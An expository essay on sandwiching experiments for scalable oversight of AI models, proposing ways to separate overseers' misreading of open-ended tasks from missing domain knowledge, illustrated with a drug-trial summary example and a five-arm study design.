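# Separating task interpretation from missing knowledge in sandwiching experiments

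## Sandwiching and the two sources of the expert–novice gap

Sandwiching is an experimental design for studying how people can supervise an AI model that knows more about a subject than they do. The researcher picks a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts must judge or steer the model's work, and the experts check at the end how well they did. The design belongs to research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems that keep working when the systems outperform their supervisors. Researchers cannot test such a method directly on a system that outperforms every human, because nobody could tell whether the method had worked. Sandwiching instead uses a model that experts still outperform, so the experts can evaluate the result.

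Researchers score the overseers' verdicts against the experts' verdicts, which form the expert reference. The expert–novice gap is the difference between experts' and overseers' accuracy or agreement when both are scored against the same reference. It can come from missing knowledge, where overseers lack a fact or skill they need to tell whether the work meets a requirement everyone accepts. It can also come from a difference in task interpretation, where overseers and experts take the task to require different things, including things nobody wrote down. Sandwiching was designed with missing knowledge in mind.

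### From proposal to protocol

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was health advice from GPT-3, then a leading language model. GPT-3 had probably learned enough about symptoms and remedies to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but with a plain prompt it tended to imitate a random internet user. The problem was how people who understood less about illness than the model could get its best advice and know that they had succeeded.

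Cotra wanted researchers to work on what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, summarizing text, and writing stories, where no simple algorithm or hard-coded signal can score the output. Go is not a fuzzy task because a game can be scored by who wins. In her version of sandwiching, researchers first train a model with demonstrations and feedback from experts, then try to match the result using only people who know less. She suggested pairing people who cannot code with a coding model, people who know little economics or physics with a model that writes long answers in those fields, and people fluent in only one of two languages with a model that translates between them.

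*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned this into a protocol with three roles. The experts have every skill the task needs and serve only as a reference. The model has most of those skills but does not reliably use them when someone simply asks. The non-experts want the task done well, but without help they can neither do it reliably nor oversee a model doing it.

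The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to get the model to perform the task properly, stopping when they are convinced that it does. The experts then compare the result with a model they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and rerun the inner loop until they can say whether techniques of that type work, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do. The long-term aim is a technique that lets non-experts succeed in the inner loop on the first attempt, without expert feedback.

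### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues also ran a first, simplified experiment with a minimal oversight technique, in which participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant and then chose an answer. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams at high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. A five-minute limit on this task kept participants from reading the whole story.

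Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a separate sample of 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group because that person did far better without the assistant than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and beat the model's best result. Someone that good is too skilled to be the kind of non-expert the experiment requires, though the researchers acknowledge that excluding these two people made it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help.

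| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best automatic prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Non-experts with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Talking to the model raised participants' individual accuracy by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, and the human-model pairs beat the model's best solo result by about ten points. On MMLU, the gap to the estimated expert score of 90% shrank from 32.8 points to 14.6. This last comparison is loose because the 90% is a guess by MMLU's makers at what a committee of experts would score. No experts took part in the experiment, and the researchers used an answer key instead. They departed from Cotra's proposal in two other ways, as participants could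 only talk to the model, not retrain it, and they saw the correct answer after each question.

Later work has made the gain harder to interpret. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the MMLU data and found that assisted participants were less likely to be right when their conversation ran past one turn. Part of the improvement might come from participants answering the questions they knew and otherwise taking the model's answer. The paper also reports a new study with questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, chosen to be hard for people without special training. The 192 participants scored 71% with a model's help, while the model alone scored 75%. So even when everyone interprets the question the same way, a higher score may come from knowledge the overseers already had and not from catching the model's mistakes.

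Everyone in the experiment largely agreed on what the questions meant. In one MMLU item, participants had to classify a deed restriction that limited later buyers to two-acre lots with single-family houses as an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. A person who has never heard of a covenant still knows that the task is to pick one of the four options, so if that person does worse than a lawyer, the reason is almost certainly something the lawyer knows. QuALITY left a little room for interpretation, and participants found the assistant less helpful on questions such as what a story's message was, but the answer key still determined which answer was correct. Bowman and colleagues list the reliance on "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limits of their results.

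Open-ended tasks leave more to interpretation. Someone who asks for a summary rarely states how long it should be, which results it must include or what omission would make it misleading, so each reader of the request fills in those points. Cotra designed sandwiching for tasks like this, which she calls fuzzy. The first experiment therefore showed that the design was workable where misreadings of the task matter least.

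### What non-experts are supposed to understand

In the protocol, the non-experts "understand the task" and lack only "some crucial skills or knowledge". A multiple-choice format with four options and an answer key nearly guarantees that they understand the task. In open-ended work, this is an assumption, and an experimenter who relies on it will attribute every disagreement between non-experts and experts to missing knowledge.

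Some newer work drops the assumption. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software and has a model draft the requirements document. This user can neither fully state what they want nor reliably check the draft. This is more realistic, but because the same person has both difficulties, one cannot tell from a single measure of the gap between non-expert and expert supervision which difficulty caused it.

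A reader's comment under Cotra's post on the forum LessWrong gives an everyday version. A business owner who knows roughly what a contract should achieve, but not the law, draws it up with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter thinks the right comparison is with an owner who is also an expert in contracts, and expects that person to write a much better one. The analogy separates knowing what is wanted from knowing the field. But the owner's idea of the goal is only rough, and part of an expert owner's advantage would be a clearer idea of what they want.

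The direct way to find out whether overseers have misread a task is to give them the experts' written explanation of what it requires, but sandwiching does not allow this. Bowman and colleagues bar the non-experts from any help or input from the experts, "including preexisting written materials", and in their medical illustration the overseers may not even consult the medical literature. Cotra had already warned against building the experts' expertise into the tools that assist the less capable group, and in the discussion under her post she endorsed keeping experts and their data out of the training process entirely. This restriction is sound because the method has to carry over to systems that outperform the best experts, where no expert will be able to write the guidance.

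An elaboration is an expert-written statement of what the task requires, given to overseers along with the original instruction. It cannot count as an oversight method because sandwiching bans expert help, but it can be used in a diagnostic arm, an extra group of overseers included only to show where the expert–novice gap comes from. If this group's verdicts move close to the experts', much of the gap came from how overseers interpreted the task. Researchers can learn this without claiming that an elaboration would be available in real oversight. The arm is a proposed addition; Bowman and colleagues did not run one.

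### A trial summary for prescribers

Suppose a clinic gives a model a drug trial report and the instruction "Summarise this trial for our prescribers." In the trial, 2.0% of patients on placebo and 1.2% of those on the drug had a stroke. The model writes that the drug cut the risk of stroke by 40%. An overseer with no medical training finds that figure in the report and approves the summary, but the expert, a clinical pharmacist, rejects it.

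The pharmacist's objection is that the summary leaves out the absolute risk. The relative reduction is the fall divided by the starting risk:

(2.0 − 1.2) / 2.0 = 0.40, or 40%.

The absolute reduction is 0.8 percentage points, so about 125 patients must take the drug for one of them to avoid a stroke. Both figures are correct, but they leave very different impressions. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* (2013) cites evidence that clinicians are more willing to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as lowering it from 2% to 1%, although the effect is the same.

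The clinic thus never stated the requirement to "give absolute as well as relative risk", but the requirement is more than the pharmacist's personal preference. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, includes both measures in its minimum list for binary outcomes. It covers trial reports and not summaries for a clinic, so an overseer could reasonably have read the clinic's instruction differently. Whose reading should count as correct is a separate problem. Even specialists do not reliably follow the guidance to report both measures. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (2026), reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials do so.

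In a second version of the summary, the model writes that the drug cut the risk of stroke by 40% in relative terms and by 4 percentage points in absolute terms. The overseer knows that both figures must appear, sees two figures and approves, although the second is five times too large. The overseer and the expert agree on the requirement, but the overseer lacks the knowledge needed to see that a fall from 2.0% to 1.2% is only 0.8 points. Medical training does not guarantee this knowledge, so an experimenter has to choose the experts with some care. *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients* (2021) found that most clinicians put a patient's chance of benefiting from a treatment near the relative reduction, and a third to a half put it even higher.

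The example also gives a concrete meaning to the other terms that these experiments need:

- A default is the assumption a judge uses to fill a point the task leaves open. The overseer's default was that any accurate figure would do, the pharmacist's that both measures must appear.
- A domain briefing gives background facts and methods of the field without saying what the task requires. Here it would explain how to work out both kinds of reduction and leave open whether the summary needs them.
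- Knowledge leakage is domain knowledge that an elaboration passes on along with the requirements. "Give both measures" leaks little; "give both, because a 40% relative reduction can be less than one point in absolute terms" teaches the overseer part of what the pharmacist knows.
- A rubric is a list of separate criteria for judging a piece of work, written for one task or a type of task: both measures appear, both are correct, the summary mentions side effects.
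- The share of the gap remaining is the expert–novice gap after a treatment, such as an elaboration or a briefing, divided by the gap before it.

### Why the split matters

The two sources need different fixes. If overseers approve bad summaries because nobody told them about absolute risk, the clinic needs a better instruction, and a cleverer way of questioning the model won't help. If they know the requirement but cannot check the figure, they may need better oversight methods rather than more instructions. The two kinds of work are also at different stages. *The Missing Layer* (2026) divides AI oversight into five layers, including specification and evaluation, and describes evaluation as maturing quickly while specification remains undeveloped. But evaluation depends on specification, because somebody has to decide what result is acceptable before a test can show whether the system has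 reached it.

A final score does not show whether a person misinterpreted the task or lacked knowledge. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents, and many of those who missed defects appeared diligent. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied considerably. When a person omitted a necessary test, they may not have realised that the behaviour mattered, or they may not have known how to check it.

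A mixed score can mislead, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the pharmacists reject 30 of 100 trial summaries, 20 because the absolute risk is missing and 10 because it is wrong. Overseers who approve everything agree with the pharmacists on 70. Adding one sentence to the instruction lets the overseers catch the 20 omissions, which raises agreement to 90. Now suppose the researchers leave the instruction alone and test a debate, in which two copies of the model argue for and against each summary. If the copy arguing against happens to complain whenever the absolute risk is missing, agreement also rises to 90, and the researchers credit debate with an improvement that the added sentence would have produced. A tool that checks the arithmetic perfectly would reach only 80 and look like the weaker method, although it would remove every error that came from missing knowledge.

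## Telling a requirement from a piece of domain knowledge

A diagnostic arm works only if an expert can write down what a task requires without also teaching the field. A serious objection is that knowing what a good answer must contain is part of being an expert. The pharmacist looks for the absolute risk without being told to, because she knows how misleading a relative figure can be on its own. An overseer who knew this would probably look for it too. On this view, misreading an open-ended task is a form of missing knowledge, and an experiment that divides the expert–novice gap between the two treats one source as if it were two.

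### The case against separating them

The classic evidence comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics the same instruction, to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and made nearly the same piles when they sorted the problems again, so neither was sorting at random. But the undergraduates put together problems about the same objects, with labels such as "blocks on inclined planes", while the doctoral students grouped problems by the law that governs the solution, such as conservation of energy.

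The researchers then wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the governing laws varied more or less independently. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted them entirely by surface features. He classified two problems as conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy, although both require conservation of momentum. In a separate exercise, experts and novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The experts circled fewer words, almost all of which the novices had also circled. So the novices had noticed the important words, but the experts inferred more from them, including conditions that the text did not always state, such as the absence of external forces.

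The instruction left little out, yet the two groups took "similar" to mean different things because they differed in how much physics they knew. This makes it harder to separate task interpretation from missing knowledge.

Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, report that attempts to replicate this famous finding frequently fail, because whether the sorting distinguishes experts from novices depends heavily on the choice of problems. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that surface similarity clearly hurt experts' performance. *Problem Representation in Experts and Novices* used arithmetic equations and found that novices tended to attend to the digits when these competed with a principle such as commutativity, but could attend to the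 principle on easier trials where nothing else varied. Those novices could evidently see the principle but had taken the comparison to be about something else. This difference in interpretation could be separated from a difference in knowledge only during the easier trials, since the novices failed to transfer what they had done.

The objection also has a more general form. In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Polanyi (1962) starts from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A medical student can learn a list of a disease's symptoms from a textbook, but the list is useless until she has learned to apply it at the bedside. Similarly, we recognise a face by relying on features we could not list. If expert judgement works like this, a pharmacist may see that a summary is misleading before she can say which phrase makes it so, and her written criteria will cover only part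 of what she responds to.

Polanyi argues that when teaching depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort, the teacher has not fully defined what the pupil has to do, and the pupil must discover the rest. An overseer who reads "do not mislead the prescriber" likewise has to work out what misleads prescribers, which is the knowledge the overseer lacks.

The sociologist Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, and the division shows how far the objection applies. Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken for no deep reason, as when people keep a secret or when an expert doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear, which he calls "mismatched saliences". Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, he considers the property of a society.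 He thinks people could in principle spell out the first two, but sees no way at present to spell out the third.

The rule about absolute risk looks relational, since it never occurred to the pharmacist that anyone would leave the figure out, and one sentence is enough to pass the rule on. Other parts of her judgement are probably collective. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Deciding how much a trial summary can simplify before it misleads seems to take a similar judgement, and no elaboration will convey all of it. The experimenter also can't rely on overseers to report what they are missing, because in Collins's account the three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who lacks them and mostly occur together.

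### A working line

Requirements often come from expertise, but an experiment only has to sort the sentences an expert writes, not the thinking behind them. A sentence states a requirement if a competent client could have chosen otherwise without making an error. It states knowledge if its truth does not depend on what anyone wants.

Software engineers have long made a similar distinction. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates conditions the customer wants to make true from conditions that hold whatever the new machine does. In a lift system, the customer wants the lift to come when someone presses the button. It is a fact about the lift that the car rises another eight inches after the motor switches off. Jackson borrows terms from grammar, calling the wish optative and the fact indicative.

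The wording of a sentence does not always show whether it is a requirement or a piece of domain knowledge. *Optative vs. indicative moods*, a teaching page on Jackson's distinction, illustrates this with the sentence that everyone on an escalator is wearing shoes and the case of someone who gets on without them. If the sentence was a statement of fact, it is now false, but if it was a rule, it still stands and that person has broken it.

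The distinction also helps to explain failures. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a door that opens when someone types a valid password. It works in an office but fails in a care home for the elderly, where residents who forget their passwords share them. The designer had the right requirement, to keep unauthorised people out, but was wrong about how people treat passwords.

If the kidneys clear the trial drug from the body, the following sentences could all appear in an elaboration written for the clinic's overseers.

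| Sentence | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the summary to one page." | Requirement | Another clinic could want two pages. |
| "Say what the drug costs." | Requirement | A clinic could leave cost to someone else. |
| "A fall from 2.0% to 1.2% is 0.8 percentage points." | Knowledge | No client can choose a different answer. |
| "Clinicians often mistake the relative reduction for a patient's chance of benefit." | Knowledge | It is a claim about clinicians that evidence could refute. |
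| "Give the absolute as well as the relative reduction." | Requirement, by convention | A clinic whose prescribers work out the absolute figure from each patient's own risk could do without it. |
| "Mention the serious side effects." | Mixed | Wanting them is a choice, but recognising which are serious takes medical knowledge. |
| "Adjust the dose for kidney function." | Mixed | It combines a fact about the drug with a wish about the summary. |
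| "Do not mislead the prescriber." | Unclassifiable as it stands | No competent client would want the opposite, yet it is not a fact. |

The sentence about kidneys combines a fact, that the drug builds up in patients whose kidneys work poorly, with a wish that the summary tell prescribers what to do about it. A clinic that keeps its dosing advice in a separate document could reasonably leave that advice out of the summary. A more exact version, with a cut-off below which prescribers should halve the dose, would be harder to separate into fact and wish, because the right cut-off depends on both how the drug behaves and how much added harm one would accept to prevent a stroke.

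Jackson's framework explains why such sentences are so common. He calls the instructions for building the machine a specification, and relates it to the other two parts like this:

E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The formula means that R follows from E and S together. In the kidney example, R is that nobody who follows the summary gives a patient a harmful dose, E is that the kidneys clear the drug, and S is "adjust the dose for kidney function". An expert works out S from R and E, and someone who knows neither R nor E can then follow S.

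In a software project, the great merit of a specification is that programmers can build to it without learning the customer's business. This is also the best answer to the inseparability objection, because it shows that people can act on a requirement without the knowledge that produced it. In a sandwiching experiment, however, the same property causes trouble. An overseer who knows nothing about how a drug leaves the body can check that a summary adjusts the dose for kidney function, and so catch an omission that only a pharmacist would have noticed. Where possible, whoever writes the elaboration should therefore split sentences that mix a requirement with a fact, putting the requirement in the elaboration and the fact in a domain briefing. Some knowledge will still get through, since overseers can infer from a request for dosing advice in kidney disease that the kidneys matter, so a study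 needs controls for that leakage.

Applying the test takes expertise, because only someone who knows the field can tell whether a client is competent or a choice is an error. This does little harm, because experts would apply the test while preparing the materials and the overseers would never have to. Two experts could classify the sentences separately and treat those they disagree about as mixed. If most sentences in a field turned out to be mixed, the inseparability objection would hold there and the experiment would not be worth running.

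### Private intent and convention

"Keep the summary to one page" and "give both measures" are both requirements, but an overseer would learn about them in different ways. The page limit is private intent, specific to this client, while the rule about both measures is a convention that people in the field take for granted.

Private intent is fairly easy to deal with, because the overseer can ask the client. It should also contribute little to the expert–novice gap. Unless someone has told her, a pharmacist knows no more than the overseer about how long this clinic wants its summaries to be. Experts have an advantage with conventions, which they absorb in training and then seldom mention, so conventions probably account for much of the gap that comes from task interpretation.

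Conventions are also where the line between a requirement and domain knowledge is least clear. This clinic could depart from the convention without error, which makes "give both measures" a requirement. But "pharmacists expect both measures" is a fact about pharmacists that a student can learn from a book. Similarly, Easterbrook lists "only a manager can assign access authority" among the domain properties, meaning the things that are true whether or not anyone builds the system. The rule is a given for the system's designer, but it is true only because somebody in the organisation decided it, and they could have decided differently. Conventions depend on what people want, but those people are usually not the client.

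Whether an overseer who doesn't know a convention has misinterpreted the task or lacks knowledge is partly a matter of definition, and no experiment can settle it. Counting conventions as requirements is practical because an overseer can follow a convention without understanding the reason for it. The reason is often domain knowledge, such as how relative figures affect prescribers, and belongs in the briefing. It would be sensible to score conventions separately from other requirements, so that a reader who considers conventions knowledge can reclassify them and see how much the result changes.

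It can also be hard to say what the convention is. Most published trials do not report both measures, so a pharmacist who insists on them may be speaking for guideline writers more than for her colleagues. Other conventions are not written down. Collins remarks that a martial artist could win by smashing the opponent's head with a baseball bat, but that it "would not be a right move", because the criteria for a right move are collective.

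### Whose reading counts as correct

So far the pharmacist has been right by assumption. Whether she is depends on which version of sandwiching the experimenter has in mind.

In one version, the non-expert owns the goal, like the business owner who needs a contract, and the experiment tests whether they can use the model's knowledge to get a result as good as an expert's. In the other, the expert's default defines success. Bowman and colleagues' protocol is closer to the second because the experts make the final judgment.

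The same verdicts lead to opposite conclusions in the two versions. In the invented case of the 100 trial summaries, the overseers who approve everything judge 70 correctly if the pharmacists' verdicts are the reference, so the gap is 30 points. Now suppose the clinic owns the goal and accepts relative figures alone, as long as every figure given is correct. The overseers are then wrong only on the 10 summaries that give a false absolute risk, so they judge 90 correctly. The pharmacists judge only 80 correctly, because they rejected 20 for an omission the clinic would accept. The gap is now minus 10 points.

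The client can be mistaken even though the goal is its own. The clinic may accept relative figures only because nobody has told it how they affect prescribers. If it would change its mind once told, its first answer rested on a factual mistake, and the pharmacist was closer to what the clinic wanted than the clinic's own instruction was. This is why the test refers to a competent client. An experimenter who lets the client decide should explain the consequences of each option before recording the choice.

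When the work has a real client, it is reasonable to let the informed client settle questions of private intent and to apply the field's conventions wherever the client has not set them aside. Neither the client's wishes nor the field's conventions determine matters of fact. If an experiment has no client, the expert's default is the only standard available, and the researchers should say that they chose it. An overseer who departs from an unstated default has made an error by that standard, but this does not show that the overseer misunderstood what anyone wanted.

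### Counting requirements and domain facts

Researchers in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with finding out what a system is for, have also run experiments in which they listed requirements alongside domain facts. In *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and colleagues (2024) had participants interview a client, played by a researcher, for 30 or 60 minutes and then write down what they had learned. The researchers had already listed every requirement, concept and process in each problem, and they scored each report by the percentage of these items it contained.

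Their two problems were a control system for a battery recycling plant, which hardly any participant would have come across, and a text messaging system, which was familiar. Within each problem, they compared people with different amounts of experience in interviewing, requirements work, software development and professional work generally. This separated knowledge of the domain from experience of the job, which are usually grouped together as "expertise".

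In the unfamiliar domain, none of the four kinds of experience made a detectable difference. Together they explained 2% of the variation among the 69 participants with complete data. In the familiar domain, each extra year of interviewing experience was associated with a score about 4.4 points higher, and each extra year of professional experience was associated with a score about 2.6 points lower. Only 29 people provided complete data there, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. At most, the results hint that skill at asking questions helps when the analyst already knows the domain. The comparison between domains is even weaker evidence, because the two problems differ in more than familiarity and the researchers did not randomly assign people to them.

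A sandwiching study could borrow the inventory, though its categories are not perfectly separate. Aranda and colleagues note that in ordinary information systems the requirements come from automating existing processes, so listing both can mean counting the same thing twice. They argue that their two problems are more like control systems, where the categories stay distinct.

The scoring is less useful for this purpose because it pools all three kinds of item. Requirements make up 15 of the 51 items for the battery plant and 28 of the 54 for the messaging system. A report that listed every concept and process but no requirements would score 71% on the first problem and 48% on the second, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether analysts in an unfamiliar field miss what the client wants or how the plant works. The checklists already mark each item's type, so someone with the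 original reports could find out by rescoring them, without new interviews.

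## Giving non-experts an expert-written elaboration

In the simplest diagnostic experiment, some overseers read an elaboration, others read only the original instruction, and the researchers compare their verdicts. The result is hard to interpret because the elaboration may teach overseers more than the experts' requirements, or overseers may not understand it. The design proposed here therefore uses five groups of overseers. None of the studies cited below ran this full design, though several of its parts have been tried separately.

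### Preparing the tasks and the elaboration

The experimenter first needs instructions that leave something important open. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 660 descriptions of machine-learning methods, each with one important detail missing, unclear or contradictory. In 163 cases, a GitHub discussion or a reproducibility report showed that someone trying to build the method had run into the gap, and also showed how to fill it. The researchers created the other 497 gaps by altering one detail of a complete description. Annotators judged that a description had a gap if two competent people could follow it and build substantially different methods, with no evidence of which one was intended. Differences in random seeds, hardware or other routine matters did not count.

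The same test works for the clinic's instruction, "Summarise this trial for our prescribers." Two competent people could follow it and differ on whether to give the absolute risk, so the instruction has a gap. They could also differ on whether to open with the drug or the disease, but that choice is routine.

Real instructions are better material than complete ones from which the experimenter has deleted a sentence. When two machine-learning researchers looked for the gaps in 100 of the IdeaAMBIG descriptions, with a third to settle disagreements, they scored 65% on the artificial gaps and 52% on the real ones. The samples were small, but all 13 language models in the study also did better on the artificial gaps. The human scores also suggest that one expert working alone will miss some of what an instruction leaves open, although to score, the researchers had to classify each gap correctly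 as well as find it. Several experts should therefore list the requirements independently and then combine their lists.

The experts who write the elaboration should not also supply the reference verdicts. If the same pharmacist wrote the elaboration and judged the summaries, overseers could come closer to her verdicts by learning her personal preferences. However, separate writers and judges may want different things. The experimenter can check for this by giving the elaboration to a few more experts. If their verdicts move away from the reference, the elaboration misstates what the judges want, and overseers who follow it will look worse than they are.

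The writers should finish the elaboration before they see any of the model's work. RubricBench, a benchmark for model judges, applies the same rule to its written criteria. A pharmacist who has just read a summary that omits the absolute risk is likely to start with the requirement to report it and forget others she would normally want. Once the elaboration is complete, two experts move its facts to the domain briefing and leave only the requirements.

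The experimenter then assigns each overseer to one arm at random. Overseers should stay in that arm, because someone who has read that both measures must appear will still know it when they reach the next summary. Moving people between arms would require fewer participants, but it is safe only when the tasks come from fields with different conventions.

Each overseer accepts or rejects the summary, marks the passage at fault and says what is wrong with it. The reasons matter because an overseer can reject a bad summary for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of long answers whose errors experts have marked, therefore scores the verdict and the stated error separately. One of its tests consists entirely of arguments that correctly classify a computer program as right or wrong but misidentify what is wrong with the program or the argument for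 it. These arguments would get full marks if only verdicts were scored.

### The five arms

Overseers in every arm receive the instruction, the trial report and the model's summary. What else they read depends on the arm. The last three columns of the table give the predicted verdicts of an ideal overseer on summaries with different errors; they are not experimental results.

| Arm | Additional text | Absolute risk missing | Absolute risk wrong | Serious side effect missing |
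|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare task | None | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Length-matched text | How the clinic files and circulates its summaries | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Elaboration only | "Give both measures of risk. Mention the serious side effects." | Rejects | Approves | Approves |
| Domain briefing only | How to work out both measures; how to tell which side effects are serious | Approves | Rejects | Approves |
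| Both | Elaboration and briefing | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Comparing the elaboration arm with the length-matched arm estimates the effect of knowing the requirements. The bare-task arm is a poor comparison because overseers who receive an elaboration also spend longer reading and may conclude that somebody expects a careful check. Comparing the bare-task and length-matched arms shows how much these other effects matter. For a fair comparison, the length-matched text has to look like guidance that someone might need.

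Extra guidance can also do harm. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. After seeing each answer, participants researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received six questions, written by the same model, to guide their research. The guided group did no better overall, judging 73% correctly against 74% for the unguided group. It did slightly worse in the first of two waves, a statistically significant difference that did not recur in the second. The researchers suspect that some participants followed the guidance mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer. If an elaboration had a similar effect, it could cancel the benefit of knowing the requirements, and a study without a length-matched arm would not detect this.

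The briefing arm, also compared with the length-matched text, shows how much domain knowledge helps people who have only the original instruction. The study also needs an arm with both texts because overseers can correct some errors only if they have both. For example, an overseer with only the elaboration knows that the summary must include serious side effects but may not realise that a fall in white blood cells mentioned in the trial report is dangerous, while an overseer with only the briefing can recognise the danger but may not realise that the clinic wants it in the summary. Since neither text alone helps in this case, researchers who ran only an elaboration arm would attribute the whole error to missing knowledge, and researchers who ran only a briefing arm would attribute it to task interpretation.

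Overseers may still differ from the experts after reading both texts. Some of that difference will come from skills that no short text can convey, such as judging how much a summary can simplify, and some from disagreement among the experts.

The briefing arm also has a weakness, because facts about the field can change how an overseer interprets the task. For example, an overseer who reads that clinicians often mistake the relative reduction for a patient's chance of benefit may start looking for the absolute figure without being asked. Removing every such fact would leave little about the field in the briefing, and experts make the same inference themselves. If the briefing and the elaboration each correct the same errors, it is more accurate to report an overlap than to attribute those errors to missing knowledge or misinterpretation alone.

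### Knowledge leakage

Moving the facts to the briefing does not remove all leakage from the elaboration. Suppose the model's summary omits liver damage. An overseer given the requirement "Mention the serious side effects" has to work out which ones are serious, whereas one given "Mention liver damage" only has to search for the word "liver". Both requirements state what the clinic wants, but the expert who wrote the second has already done the medical reasoning.

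A general requirement can also reveal the flaw if it appears alone. An overseer who receives only a sentence about absolute risk will guess that the absolute risk is the problem. A safer approach is to write one elaboration covering everything the experts want from a type of task, such as trial summaries, and to use it with both sound and flawed summaries. Most of its requirements will then be unrelated to the error in any one summary, and overseers who treat every requirement as a hint will reject sound work.

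Showing people where to look can help them a great deal. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of that paper, cites an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they also saw critiques written by a model. An elaboration should state what any acceptable piece of work needs. If it in effect comments on the particular summary being judged, the experiment is testing a critique instead.

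The experimenter can check for leaked knowledge by quizzing people before and after they read. The questions should test facts and skills rather than requirements, such as how many percentage points separate two groups if 3.0% of one and 2.4% of the other have a heart attack. The two versions of the quiz need different questions of equal difficulty, and because people improve with practice, the gain after reading the elaboration should be compared with the gain after reading the length-matched text. A quiz can alert overseers to the arithmetic, so it should be given to a separate group who read the texts but judge no summaries. A clear gain is evidence of leakage, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a short quiz covers only a few of the facts the elaboration might have taught.

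Expert raters can examine the text directly. The experimenter mixes sentences from the elaboration and the briefing, and the raters, who do not know the source of each sentence, label it as a requirement, a fact or a mixture. They then see the flawed summary with its error marked and say whether each sentence would lead an untrained reader to the error. The labelling comes first because almost any sentence about risk looks like a hint to someone who already knows that the risk figure is wrong. Ma and colleagues used a similar order to check their descriptions, where two annotators listed possible gaps before seeing the intended one. The intended gap was the only main one in 94.5% of cases, and the researchers revised, split or dropped the rest.

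They also excluded any altered description that revealed the missing detail ("resolution leakage"). An equivalent rule for elaborations would exclude any sentence that lets a reader find the error by matching words.

The third check uses errors unrelated to the elaboration. The experimenter might take a summary that satisfies every requirement and change the drug's dose to one that a pharmacist would recognise as impossible. If the elaboration does not cover doses, overseers who have read it should find this error no more often than those who read the length-matched text. If they find it more often, they have learned something about medicine or are taking more care, and their gain on the other summaries is suspect too. They might also find it less often, because they are occupied with checking the requirements. This check can miss a sentence in the elaboration that points to one particular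 flaw, so the raters are still needed.

If a pilot reveals leakage, the experts can rewrite the sentences that cause it before the main study. If the researchers find leakage after the main study, they can report results separately for tasks whose elaborations passed all three checks, but those tasks may differ from the rest.

### Checking that the elaboration closes the gap

An elaboration that leaks no knowledge can still be too vague to help. Poor guidance may partly explain the null result in *Confirmation bias*. For the 12 questions that the model got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked experts which guiding questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. On average, the experts chose only 39% of the guiding questions. With an elaboration that weak, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that task interpretation hardly mattered.

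IdeaAMBIG contains a test that would catch this before the study begins. Ma and colleagues gave language models a description of a method, told them where the gap was, and had them write either a question for its author or an instruction to consult a source such as the code. A question was sufficient if a direct answer would supply the missing detail.

One of the failures concerned TimeMixer, a forecasting model. The description did not say how to feed in past values of outside variables. The question from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, was whether these values should go in through the main input or alongside it as covariates. This was the right subject, but if the answer was the main input, a programmer would also need to know whether to switch off a setting that treats each input channel separately. The question did not cover that setting, so a truthful reply could still have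 left the programmer guessing. On the real gaps, about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's questions and instructions were sufficient.

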